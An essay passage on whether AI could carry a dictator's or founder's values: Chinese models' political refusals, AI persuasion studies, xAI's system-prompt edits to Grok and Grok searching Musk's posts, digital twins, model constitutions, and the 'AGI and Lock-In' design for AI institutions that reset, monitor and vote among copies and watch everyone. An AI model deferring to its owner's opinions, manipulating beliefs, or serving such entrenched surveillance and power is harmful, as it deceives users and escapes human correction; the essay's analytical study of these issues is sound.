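Chinese schools have been more careful with chatbots. China introduced textbooks on Xi's thought from primary school upwards in 2021, and schools in Beijing have had to teach at least eight hours a year about AI since the autumn of 2025. But the education ministry's 2025 guidelines told primary schools not to let pupils use open-ended text generators on their own. The Germans with the most lasting antisemitism were 15 or younger when Nazi schooling ended, and many were much younger. If early teaching matters that much, China has limited chatbot use among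 some of the children whom chatbots might influence most.

### How Chinese models answer

Most of the measurements so far concern what Chinese models won't discuss. Pan and Xu asked nine models from China and the United States 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question 100 times. When the questions were in Chinese, the Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, while no American model refused more than 3%. Three of the four Chinese models dated from 2023, but DeepSeek's 2025 model still refused about 36% of the time. It also gave completely inaccurate answers about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

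The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, which makes it unlikely that technical weakness or different customers explain all of it. The Chinese model that refused least was the only one released before the 2023 rules took effect. Pan and Xu don't claim to have proved that the rules caused the refusals, because that model may also have refused less because it came from a university.

Newer models follow a more specific pattern, refusing political requests more often when they are set in China. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China and 24% of those set in a foreign democracy. American models refused 23% and none, respectively. When asked in Chinese, the models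 more often avoided the request without refusing, for instance by recommending official channels. These evasions made up 23% of political answers in Chinese and 2% in English.

The Chinese models also refused 60% of requests for help with organising people, compared with 33% of requests for help with expressing an opinion. They refused 54% of requests to organise people in *support* of the government. That looks like an attempt to stop people from coordinating, whatever they believe. In Kuran's terms, such a chatbot does little to change private opinions but makes it harder for people to discover that others share them. It could help a regime survive without making anyone more loyal to its doctrine.

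The models also don't all teach the same doctrine yet, so what a Chinese teenager learned about politics from a chatbot would depend on which one he used. In Pan and Xu's tests, the most restrictive Chinese model refused six times as often as the least restrictive. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically important people and rated how favourable the descriptions were. They found differences between regions of the world, and also between Chinese models aimed at domestic users and those aimed at users abroad.

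### Can AI change what people believe?

An AI teacher of doctrine would have to persuade its pupils as well as keep things from them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding comparison of AI and human persuaders so far. In three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages for about 15 minutes with a human or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey workers to world debating champions, and the best could win £1,000.

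| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 14 points |

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount it can write. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants were almost completely unable to tell when their partner was making things up.

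Experiments in 2025 had supported the same conclusion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) summarises large studies in which factual detail increased persuasion more than tailoring the message to the individual or using a bigger model. In one set of studies, Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for candidates before real elections. The chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points on a 100-point scale in Canada and Poland, and by about four in the United States when arguing for Kamala Harris.

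Most of the effect wears off. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to a children's charity. Compared with the control group, a conversation with the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser by about 7 pence. Neither had a detectable effect on donations when participants were asked again about four and a half months later.

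A pupil would have thousands of conversations, and nobody knows how their effects would combine. Suppose the effect of one conversation fades at a steady rate from 12.9 points to 1.9 in ten months, halving roughly every three and a half months. If pupils had one conversation a month and each only restored the original effect, their opinions would never move more than 12.9 points. If each conversation added its full effect to what remained of the earlier ones, the total would level off at about 74 points. The second figure is surely too high, since repeated arguments become less persuasive and people who already agree have less room to move. We can't determine from the experiments where the true effect lies between these two figures.

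They also took place under conditions quite unlike a school in a dictatorship. The participants were paid adult volunteers, and the debaters had picked the subjects they expected to argue most persuasively. Afterwards everyone returned to a country where they could hear opposing views. The effect might fade far less in a child who heard the same argument at school, at home and on television. But a teenager may well resent years of lessons on the founder's doctrine, whereas a volunteer has no reason to resent a single conversation about British policy. Fear of punishment would also make the same measurements useless in such a school, because nobody could tell whether pupils believed the doctrine or were pretending to.

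### One tutor for every child

A single AI tutor could teach every child in the country, which could reduce some of the variation that comes from human teachers, who may skip a chapter or joke about it. It would also stop the gradual loss from one generation of teachers to the next, because each cohort would learn from the original rather than from people who had learned it secondhand. If 90% of the commitment got through to each cohort, the fifth generation would still have 90%, rather than the 59% that would remain if each generation had taught the next.

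The tutor could also look for doubt. A teacher with 40 pupils hears few of their questions, but software could store every question for ten years, find the point where a child stopped being convinced, and try another argument or report the child to the police.

That last possibility would undermine the others, because children who learned that awkward questions got their parents into trouble would stop asking them, and the records would fill up with correct answers. To detect doubt, a tutor has to let pupils express it safely. The Chinese models in Liu and colleagues' experiment refused 42% of requests to criticise a government even when nobody proposed to organise anything. As they point out, authoritarian governments have often tolerated such criticism because they can learn from it what people are unhappy about. A model that refuses these requests leaves the rulers less well informed.

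Doctrine that conflicts with daily life would still be hard to teach. People may not notice a false claim about housing policy in a fast-moving conversation, but a hungry child who hears that the harvest broke all records will mostly learn to distrust the tutor, and parents could confirm the suspicion. Pupils are much less likely to reject claims about distant enemies or the founder's heroic youth, since few can check them. Nazi schools had some success teaching such claims, by building on a hatred that many families already held. Their example also suggests that successful teaching need not make a regime milder. Believers may need less policing, but if they have been taught to hate a group, they may be more willing to persecute it.

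The biggest difficulty for a founder is that whoever controls the AI tutor can change what it teaches. The Chinese Communist Party began its textbook reform of the 2000s less than a decade after its 1992 reform, but it needed six years to bring the new high-school books to nearly every province, partly because it had to retrain the teachers. A model could be changed overnight, as xAI has shown by editing the instructions of its chatbot, Grok. Some controls don't require changing the model. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek on 646 sensitive topics, describes a case in which the company's service returned an error message instead of an answer.

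Teachers are slow to change partly because they go on believing what they learned when they were young. This makes it harder for a founder to have every class taught exactly the same thing, but after his death it may protect his doctrine from his heirs. When Kim Jong-un gave up his grandfather's promise to reunify Korea, the country was full of adults who had taught it or learned it at school. If a single AI tutor had taught every class, he would still have had to deal with those adults, but he could have removed the promise from lessons immediately, and children starting school after that need never have heard of it.

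## Putting one person's values into an AI model

Somebody has to put a founder's values into an AI tutor or successor before it can carry them. The best-documented case of an owner trying to change a model's opinions is Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in 2023. Musk posts his political views many times a day on X, the social network he owns, and often complains there when Grok contradicts them. He says he wants a politically neutral, "maximally truth-seeking" chatbot, not a copy of himself. Grok is therefore evidence about how well an owner can correct a model's opinions, which should be easier than making it reproduce all of his own.

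### Correcting Grok

xAI made most of its corrections through the system prompt, a text that a company places ahead of every conversation. In February 2025 users discovered that somebody had used it to stop Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. The company blamed a recent recruit from OpenAI, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

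On 14 May somebody changed the prompt again, and Grok began posting about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI called the change unauthorised and, in a statement quoted by IT-Online, admitted that it "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the company promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from editing them without review, and have staff monitor its answers around the clock.

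The July episode was worse. In June, Grok had said that right-wing political violence in America tends to be deadlier than left-wing violence, which several studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. By 6 July, Grok's prompt included an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Late the next day xAI released another update, and for 16 hours Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and said the update had brought back old instructions that changed how Grok interpreted users' posts, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

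xAI released a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July. Two days later the programmer Simon Willison asked it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. As Willison (2025), in *Grok*, recounts, the model searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and then answered "Israel". Nothing in the system prompt told it to consult Musk. The prompt asked for sources representing all sides. Another user who asked the same question got "Palestine", after Grok had searched for its own earlier statements instead. When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", he got a long answer with a table of arguments.

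Willison guessed that the model had learned who owned xAI and looked up the owner's opinion when a user asked for the model's. xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July and added a line to the prompt requiring Grok to base its answers on "independent analysis", not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. xAI had already written that it did not want the model to defer to Musk and was working on a fix to the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

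A model that looks up its owner's latest posts defers to him while he is alive, but it doesn't contain his values. After his death there would be no new posts.

The published prompts are also an incomplete record. xAI blamed the July episode partly on an instruction not to fear offending "people who are politically correct", but Willison could not find that text in the company's published prompt history.

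### Instructions and training

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which determine what text it is likely to produce next. A company sets these weights by first training the model to predict an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and then training it further on examples and ratings of good answers. A system prompt gives the model extra text to take into account without changing the weights, and its influence ends when somebody deletes it.

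Even so, prompts can have large effects. The *New York Times* put 41 questions from a University of Chicago survey to Grok under the successive prompts that xAI had used, and The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* gives some of the results. Under the May prompt, Grok gave no answer on whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, but under the July prompt it answered that the left had been. Its answer on the number of genders changed from potentially infinite on 8 July to two by 11 July. A version for businesses, which ran without these prompts, gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini.

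But the prompts were a clumsy way to convey a set of opinions. The *Times*, as quoted by FlowingData (2025), reported that by 11 July more than half of Grok's answers had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy, while about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. An instruction to be politically incorrect doesn't include a position on abortion, so the model has to fill that in from its training, and the result may not be what the owner intended.

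Musk reached a similar conclusion. On 12 July he wrote that he had spent several hours on the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming from the foundation model, meaning the model produced by training (Maginative reproduces the post). He promised to train the next one on more carefully chosen data. In June he had proposed having Grok rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" so that xAI could retrain Grok on the result.

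An owner can correct an answer that he notices. When Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer became low fertility rates, one of his long-standing worries (WUSF, 2025). But he can't do this for every question people might ask. A later prompt, which *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces, instructs Grok to "trust your own knowledge and values" when a question concerns its identity. That instruction would help a founder only if training had already given the model his values.

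### Grok's politics in 2026

In March 2026 Musk called the new Grok 4.20 "BASED", slang for unashamed of unfashionable opinions. Fox News' *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* reported that Grok answered no when asked whether America is on stolen land, while ChatGPT and Claude answered yes and Gemini called the question complex. But Musk had chosen which answers to publicise, and independent tests that year produced less consistent results.

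In June the *Washington Post* asked several models about disputed policies, limited their replies to 30 words and had a reporter score them. Grok gave only left-leaning arguments in 40% of its replies, only right-leaning ones in 33% and both in 27%, according to Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments in about 80% of its replies. Grok was therefore well to the right of ChatGPT but, on average, slightly left of centre.

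A test in October suggested that Grok 4.7 has a strong Republican bias. Convovo, a research studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked it to name one candidate to vote for in each of nearly 500 American races. Grok named the Republican in 92% of its answers, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97%. The consumer apps declined to choose when Convovo asked them directly. Grok often cited conservative sources, including a Christian voter guide in 39% of its answers.

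Parikh then repeated 30 of the races with web search switched off. GPT still chose 24 Democrats and one Republican, but Grok refused to choose in 27 races and picked Democrats in the other three. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*, he concluded that GPT's preference was "in the weights", while Grok's came from what it searched for and which sources it found. If so, much of Grok's conservatism depended on other people's websites, and an AI successor built the same way would change its politics when the sources it used most changed theirs.

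That conclusion is tentative because thirty races is a small sample and a refusal is weak evidence of what a model would otherwise prefer. UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats* notes that every request to Grok included about 1,240 tokens, or word fragments, that the researchers could neither see nor remove. xAI could have put political instructions there.

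Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that xAI's model writes, provides a larger body of text. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared its biographies of 1,614 American politicians with Wikipedia's. For every sentence, a separate model estimated the probability that the author supported conservatives and the probability that the author supported liberals. An article's lean is the average of the first minus the average of the second. For the 1,022 politicians who had voted in Congress, the difference between the two encyclopedias in November 2026 was roughly

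extra rightward lean on Grokipedia = 0.067 + 0.227 × ideology

where ideology is a score based on the politician's votes, from about −1 for the most liberal to 1 for the most conservative. The formula gives zero at about −0.3. Politicians to the left of that point tended to get articles that leaned further left than Wikipedia's, and everyone else tended to get articles that leaned further right.

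The entries on politicians did not all shift in one direction, as they would have if the encyclopedia simply promoted Musk's politics. Koch and Posztos also found no detectable extra shift for 27 Republicans in races where Musk's political committee had spent at least $100,000. They suggest that the model may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters, but their method can't distinguish taking a side from describing that side at greater length.

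Grok also continues to contradict its owner. In November 2026, *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* (Landymore, 2026) reported that it had criticised Musk for the company he kept on X. A year earlier, Grok had praised him extravagantly for a time, which Musk blamed on users manipulating it. xAI officially wants Grok to be independent of Musk, so a disagreement isn't necessarily a failure. But although he has complained about Grok's politics for years and has one of the world's largest AI companies at his disposal, the model's leanings still depend heavily on the prompt, the search results and the form of the question.

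### Simulating particular people

Other researchers have deliberately tried to copy individuals. In an early attempt, *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser (2023) trained GPT-3 further on the books and articles of Daniel Dennett, who was then alive and willing to help. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions, collected four answers to each from the model, and asked people to pick Dennett's answer from the five. Experts on his work picked it 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. That is impressive for a model from 2020, but the test mainly measures whether the model's answers sound like Dennett, and he might still have rejected an answer that did.

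In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) compared people's survey answers with those of AI simulations of them. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. Park and colleagues then gave each transcript to a language model and had it answer surveys as that person. The participants answered the same surveys themselves twice, two weeks apart.

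The simulations matched about 69% of the participants' answers on the General Social Survey. The participants matched their own earlier answers only 81% of the time, and dividing the first figure by the second gives the widely reported accuracy of 85%. This adjustment is reasonable, since a copy shouldn't be expected to be more consistent than the original. But simulations given only a person's age, sex, race and political ideology scored 71% on the same scale, so the two-hour interview added about 14 points.

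Later tests of such simulations, which researchers now call "digital twins", were larger and less encouraging. Olivier Toubia and colleagues at Columbia University collected answers to more than 500 questions from over 2,000 Americans and built a twin of each person. On questions the researchers had held back, the twins matched people's answers about 88% as closely as the people themselves did on a retest. Tianyi Peng, Toubia and colleagues then ran 19 new studies on members of this panel and their twins, covering 164 outcomes (*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, 2025). The average correlation between a person's answers and the twin's was only about 0.2.

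| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw accuracy | The simulation's answers with the person's | 69% (Park and colleagues) |
| Normalised accuracy | Raw accuracy with the person's own consistency | 85% (Park and colleagues) |
| Correlation | Differences between people with differences between their twins | About 0.2 (Peng and colleagues) |

Accuracy can be high even when correlation is low. If 80 out of 100 people answered yes to a question, twins that always answered yes would have a raw accuracy of 80%. If people repeated their own answers 90% of the time, the twins' normalised accuracy would be 89%. But they would be useless for finding the 20 people who disagreed, and correlation measures that ability. With a correlation of 0.2, and scores that follow a bell curve, the twins would correctly identify which of two people had the higher score about 56% of the time, compared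 with 50% for random guessing.

The choice of measure doesn't explain the whole difference. Park and colleagues also reported some correlations, adjusted for people's own consistency, of 0.80 for personality and 0.66 for behaviour in games with money at stake. Their simulations started from interviews instead of questionnaires and answered different questions. Still, the lower figure for games should worry a founder, because an AI successor would have to make decisions as well as express opinions.

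Correlation is the more relevant measure for a founder, because a copy of Lenin needs to capture how he differed from most Russians. Peng and colleagues found that their twins worked better for political moderates than for people with more extreme views, so a revolutionary may be harder to copy. But founders leave behind far more material than a two-hour interview. The standard Russian edition of Lenin's works has 55 volumes. However, much of what a politician writes is meant to persuade or mislead, and a model trained on all of it might reproduce his propaganda better than his actual reasons.

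### Speeches for dead politicians

Political parties have already used AI to imitate dead leaders. In January 2024 an AI version of M. Karunanidhi, who had led the DMK party in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu and died in 2018, appeared on a screen at a book launch and praised the government of his son, M. K. Stalin. A month later the rival AIADMK released a recording in an AI version of the voice of its late leader, Jayalalithaa, asking people to support her successor. In Indonesia, a senior politician in Golkar, the party through which the dictator Suharto had ruled, posted a video before the 2024 elections in which an AI version of Suharto, who died in 2008, urged people to vote for Golkar's candidates.

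In these cases the software supplied the face or the voice, and the living politicians' side chose the message. Nobody had asked a model trained on Karunanidhi's life what he would have thought of his son's government. The arrangement resembled North Korea's, where an heir decides what the founder's ideas require and credits the founder. A convincing voice makes this easier, because supporters hear what sounds like the founder endorsing a decision that somebody else made after his death.

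### Writing the values down

A company can write down the values it wants, instead of copying a person, and train a model on the document. Anthropic does this with its constitution for Claude. The first version, from May 2023, was a list of short principles from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced it with a much longer document that explains its reasoning. The company uses this document at several stages of training.

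The constitution sets only a few absolute rules. For example, Claude must never help make weapons capable of mass casualties or help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate power. A dictator who wanted Claude as his successor would first have to remove the rule against seizing power. For most other decisions, Anthropic prefers to train judgement, because it worries that a model may learn broader lessons from narrow rules than its makers intended. A model that always had to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this did the user no good, might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the user. Musk's difficulty with an instruction to be politically incorrect is similar, since a model may also draw too broad a lesson from that instruction.

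OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it first published in May 2024. The document mostly ranks whose instructions the model should follow, and covers this in more detail than what the model should value. OpenAI's own rules come first, then those of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's requests, and finally defaults that people may change. One principle, which OpenAI cited to Fox News when political bias came up, is that the model should "assume an objective point of view".

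Both companies expect to change these documents. OpenAI issued five dated revisions in 2025, including one in December that added principles for users under 18. Anthropic has revised its constitution less often but more thoroughly. The company writes that parts of the current text will probably look "misguided and perhaps even deeply wrong in retrospect", and it asks Claude models for their comments. A founder who wanted permanence could use the same method but forbid all amendments. He would then need a way to stop whoever controlled the training from ignoring the ban.

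Groups of employees wrote both documents with the public in mind, so neither describes one person's values. A founder could write a franker document about his own. But he would have to know his values well enough to write them down, including how he would choose when two of them conflicted, and many people discover that only when they have to choose.

### Questions the founder never faced

Models can now reproduce much of a person's style and many of his stated opinions. A successor's hardest task would be deciding matters on which the founder left no opinion. Grok once came close to doing this for Musk. In July 2025 a user asked whom it supported for mayor of New York, and it found no mention of the election in Musk's recent posts. It then wrote that the proposals of the Democrat, Zohran Mamdani, such as a $30 minimum wage, could conflict with "Elon's vision", according to eNCA's *Latest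 Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers*. Four months later Musk urged New Yorkers to vote for Mamdani's rival Andrew Cuomo. Grok's guess was right, but almost anyone who followed American politics could have made it.

Unexpected decisions are a better test of such a model. Until early 1921, Lenin's government seized grain from the peasants. That March, facing peasant revolts and a mutiny at the Kronstadt naval base, Lenin replaced the seizures with a tax and let peasants sell their surplus. A model trained on everything he had written by 1920 would probably have recommended more seizures. After his death, Nikolai Bukharin quoted him to defend keeping the market, and Stalin quoted him to justify abolishing it. No amount of text could prove which of them Lenin would have supported in 1929.

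Founders' views also change. Musk says he voted for Joe Biden in 2020. IBTimes UK, citing Bloomberg, reports that by October 2026 he had given more than $445 million to mostly Republican groups for that year's elections. Even a perfect copy of his 2020 opinions would be a poor guide to his later ones. A founder therefore has to decide which version of his views the AI should follow, or let it predict how they would have kept changing.

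A living founder could test his AI successor by recording his decisions on new questions and hiding them until the system gave its own. Convincing results would take a long time. If the two agreed in all of n cases, the true rate of disagreement could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n, so 300 perfect matches would leave room for a rate of 1%. At that rate, a successor that made 1,000 decisions a year would contradict the founder about ten times a year. Some mismatches would come from the founder's own inconsistency, since participants in Park and colleagues' study changed about a fifth of their survey answers within two weeks. The test could cover only questions that somebody thought to ask while he was alive. Lenin, who died in 1924, could have tested such a system on grain and railways but not on nuclear weapons.

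## An AI institution built to keep its founder's values

Lenin died before nuclear weapons existed, so his successors could not ask him about them. The most developed proposal for avoiding this problem is *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman first released the paper in 2022. It describes an institution run by AI systems that could consult its founder, or a close substitute for him, for as long as the institution existed.

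"AGI and Lock-In," by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that people could build an AI institution that keeps its founder's values, but says little about whether anyone will. The three assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They think that, with AGI, people could store a detailed set of values without loss and build an institution that competently pursued those values until something outside stopped it. If most of the world's economic and military powers backed the institution, it could last for millions of years and perhaps trillions. They don't claim this would be possible as soon as AGI arrived, since making the systems stable enough might take years more.

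### Storing a founder's judgement

North Korea preserved Kim Il-sung's words, but they don't cover every case. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman similarly point out that the Bible's writers still influence the world through its text, but that nobody can find out what they would have thought about a moral problem created by a new technology. The institution would therefore store a mind that could answer such questions.

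One candidate is a whole-brain emulation of the founder. In 2008 Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom outlined how one might scan a preserved brain in very fine detail, work out how its cells connect and behave, and run the result on a computer. Nobody is close to doing this for a person. In 2024 researchers finished a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. An emulation would also need to reproduce how the cells behave, which a wiring map alone does not show.

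The Soviet government kept Lenin's brain after his death, and the German neurologist Oskar Vogt and his assistants cut it into about 31,000 slices to look for the source of his genius. Nobody could recover Lenin's opinions from the slices. Even a perfect scan would have captured the damage from a series of strokes that had left him unable to speak. A founder would do better to be scanned while healthy, but the most plausible methods would destroy the brain.

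A founder could instead have an AI system built to preserve his values. It could discuss difficult cases with him for years and use an enormous record of his life to predict what he would have thought. The digital twins in recent experiments are an early and rather poor version of such a system.

Keeping the data intact is much easier. In a reply to a reader, Finnveden started from an error rate for ordinary computer memory of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per bit per day, a bit being a single 0 or 1. At that rate, one unprotected bit has only a 0.4% chance of lasting a billion years. Now suppose the computer stores each bit three times and once a day resets all three to the majority value. An error survives only if two of the three fail on the same day, which has a probability of

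3 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)² ≈ 7 × 10⁻²²

a day, or about one in four billion over a billion years. A mind contains a great many bits, but extra copies deal with that too. By the same method, with five copies of each bit, a petabyte (a million gigabytes) would have roughly a 0.01% chance of containing even one error after a billion years.

The calculation assumes that someone replaces worn-out hardware and that errors happen independently. A single event, such as a meteor strike, could destroy every copy in one computer, so the institution would also keep copies on different continents. Then only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all. AI systems with nuclear power could survive the years of darkness after a large asteroid impact, when most people would starve.

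### A fresh copy for each hard case

Perfect storage keeps the founder's mind as it was on the day of the scan, but an institution that governs has to keep learning. Human values seem to be spread across habits, intuitions and ways of thinking that experience changes. If AI systems are similar, the goals of any system that operates for long enough might change too. If an AI system instead kept its goals entirely separate from its knowledge, learning would not affect them, and preserving them would mostly mean protecting the stored copy.

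The proposed solution is to leave the original untouched and start a new copy whenever a hard case comes up. The copy learns only what it needs to judge that case.

Suppose North Korea had stored Kim Il-sung's mind in early 1994 and asked a copy in 2023 whether to give up reunification. The copy would have needed to hear about the famine, the nuclear arsenal and how rich the South had become. If it had then agreed to two permanent states, it would be unclear whether its values had drifted or it had responded to the news as the founder himself would have.

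Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that whether a verdict counts as drift depends on the goal, but they suggest some signs of it. The verdict might plainly contradict what the founder said he valued. A less informed copy, given a short, honest summary of the verdict, might be certain that it broke a rule the founder never wanted broken. Or the verdict might change with the order of the arguments.

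They admit that a good decision can usually be summarised so that it sounds terrible. In 1920, Lenin might well have called the market policy he adopted in 1921 a betrayal. The less informed copy would therefore need to be very sure before it overruled the other, and a founder who sometimes changed course would have to accept that this check might block his best decisions.

For an important case, the institution would start several copies of its AI, give each a different summary with the evidence in a different order, let them discuss which summaries were fair, and compare their verdicts. If they still disagreed, it could take a majority vote.

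How much a vote helps depends on why the copies make mistakes. Suppose each copy misjudges 5% of cases, and the mistakes are independent. A majority of five is wrong only if at least three are wrong together:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

But if the same cases mislead all five copies, voting doesn't correct the errors. In the middle column of the table, one case in a hundred misleads every copy, and each copy independently misjudges 4% of the rest.

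| Number of copies | All mistakes independent | One case in 100 misleads every copy | All mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 1.5% | 5% |
| 5 | 0.12% | 1.1% | 5% |
| 11 | 0.0006% | 1.0% | 5% |

An institution that made 1,000 hard decisions a year with five copies would get about one wrong in the first case, 11 in the second and 50 in the third. Adding more than five copies hardly helps unless their mistakes are independent.

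Copies of one mind are likely to share many mistakes. Varying the summaries they receive removes errors that come from the briefing, but not errors in the original mind. In 1958 Mao believed that planting crops very close together would raise yields, and every copy of him from that year would have voted for it. Those votes would at least have been faithful to Mao. It would be worse for a founder if the engineers had misunderstood his values when they built the system, because every copy would then share the mistake and the institution would preserve it for as long as it lasted.

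### Keeping the other systems loyal

The judges would decide only the hard cases. A much larger number of AI systems that learn on the job would handle everything else, and these are the most likely to drift. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman tentatively suggest that these workers should aim to do what the judges would want, instead of each carrying its own version of the founder's values. Supervisors could then test a worker by comparing its prediction of the judges' answer with the real one, and a worker that met something unfamiliar would have a reason to ask. One bad ruling by the judges would spread to all the workers, so the three researchers would have several judges settle their differences before anyone acted on the result.

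The institution would often reset workers to a version that it had tested thoroughly. Some jobs need long experience, and there other systems that had learned less would watch for anything catastrophic. If engineers needed a new skill, the institution would look for the smallest change to a trusted system that supplied it, then test the changed system before using it widely. (All this could be a serious wrong if AI systems have interests of their own, as Finnveden and his co-authors acknowledge. An unscrupulous founder might do it anyway.)

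Some argument or discovery might still turn the copies against the founder's principles or divide them permanently. A cautious institution could then choose a safe option over the best one, and build simple systems to recognise the troublesome argument and keep it from the other copies. It could go further and forbid philosophy altogether, which could preserve even a doctrine that would not survive examination. As a last resort, it could stop technological and social change so that no case arose that the founder had not considered.

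Stagnation would eventually endanger even a regime that accepts poverty. In about a billion years, the Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable, and a civilisation that had stopped inventing too early could not leave.

### What the proposal takes for granted

Nobody has yet solved alignment, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge. They expect a solution to be possible with enough time and effort, partly because engineers could build AI systems without the desires for status or survival that distract human officials, and could test them in thousands of simulated emergencies. They think that if people kept building more capable systems without solving alignment, AI systems with goals no founder had chosen would probably end up ruling.

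*Against Coercion* (2026) disputes that anyone can install values by force. It argues that an AI able to respond to reasons, and trained under the threat that its makers will alter its weights, would treat a constitution's rules "not as intrinsic values, but as external constraints". If so, constant testing and resetting might produce obedience that lasts only as long as the threat. But this is a philosophical prediction about future systems, and it depends heavily on whether such a system would already have values for the new ones to constrain.

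The institution also needs unrivalled military and economic power. It would use AI systems in place of soldiers and officials who might refuse orders, and could make enough of them to watch everyone. Finnveden and his co-authors estimated in 2022 that renting as much computing power as a human brain has cost about $10 an hour. At that rate, watching one person around the clock would cost about $88,000 a year, several times what the average person in the world produces. By their account, the price of computing has fallen between sixfold and 300-fold per decade, and a hundredfold fall would bring the yearly cost below $900. They doubt that a dominant institution would need to watch people so closely, since it mainly has to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival power or escaping into space. They are least sure about cybersecurity, because one successful attack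 could do worldwide damage when power is so centralised.

They consider the arguments about storage and defence solid but are less certain about faithful execution. They know of no convincing objection to total stability, but they can't show they have ruled out every source of drift. They think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate almost all internal drift if it wanted to.

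They are most confident about a civilisation that lasts for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so without changing at all. A founder who wanted his state to grow, invent things and settle other planets while keeping his doctrine would therefore be relying on the weaker part of the argument.

### Consulting Madison and Hamilton

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill reduces the proposal to four steps: aligning an AGI with a constitution, giving it the power to enforce that constitution, storing copies of it in several places, and periodically reloading the original to check that later versions still have the same aims. He compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the American constitution means, instead of leaving that to the Supreme Court. In a summary, Forethought's *The trajectory of the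 future could soon get set in stone*, he adds that the ghosts' views would be "decisive".

That last condition is essential. In the winter of 1922–23 Lenin dictated notes recommending that the party remove Stalin as general secretary. Delegates to a party congress heard them in May 1924, four months after Lenin's death. His advice was clear, but the leadership had the power to ignore it and kept Stalin in his post.

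AI versions of the founders might also disagree with each other. In 1791 Hamilton wanted Congress to charter a national bank, and Madison told Congress that the Constitution gave it no such power. As president in 1816, Madison signed a law creating a second national bank. The institution would therefore need a rule for which founder to follow and from which year, and whoever wrote that rule would settle some of the questions in advance.

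Control over the copies is a larger problem. Someone has to decide when a case is hard enough to need a copy, which copy to start, what to tell it and whether to announce the answer. That person would be a living interpreter of the founder's ideology, as Kim Jong-un already is, but could claim the founder's approval far more convincingly. If Stalin had controlled an emulated Lenin in 1929, he could have asked about collective farms a hundred times, with a different briefing each time, and published the reply he liked.

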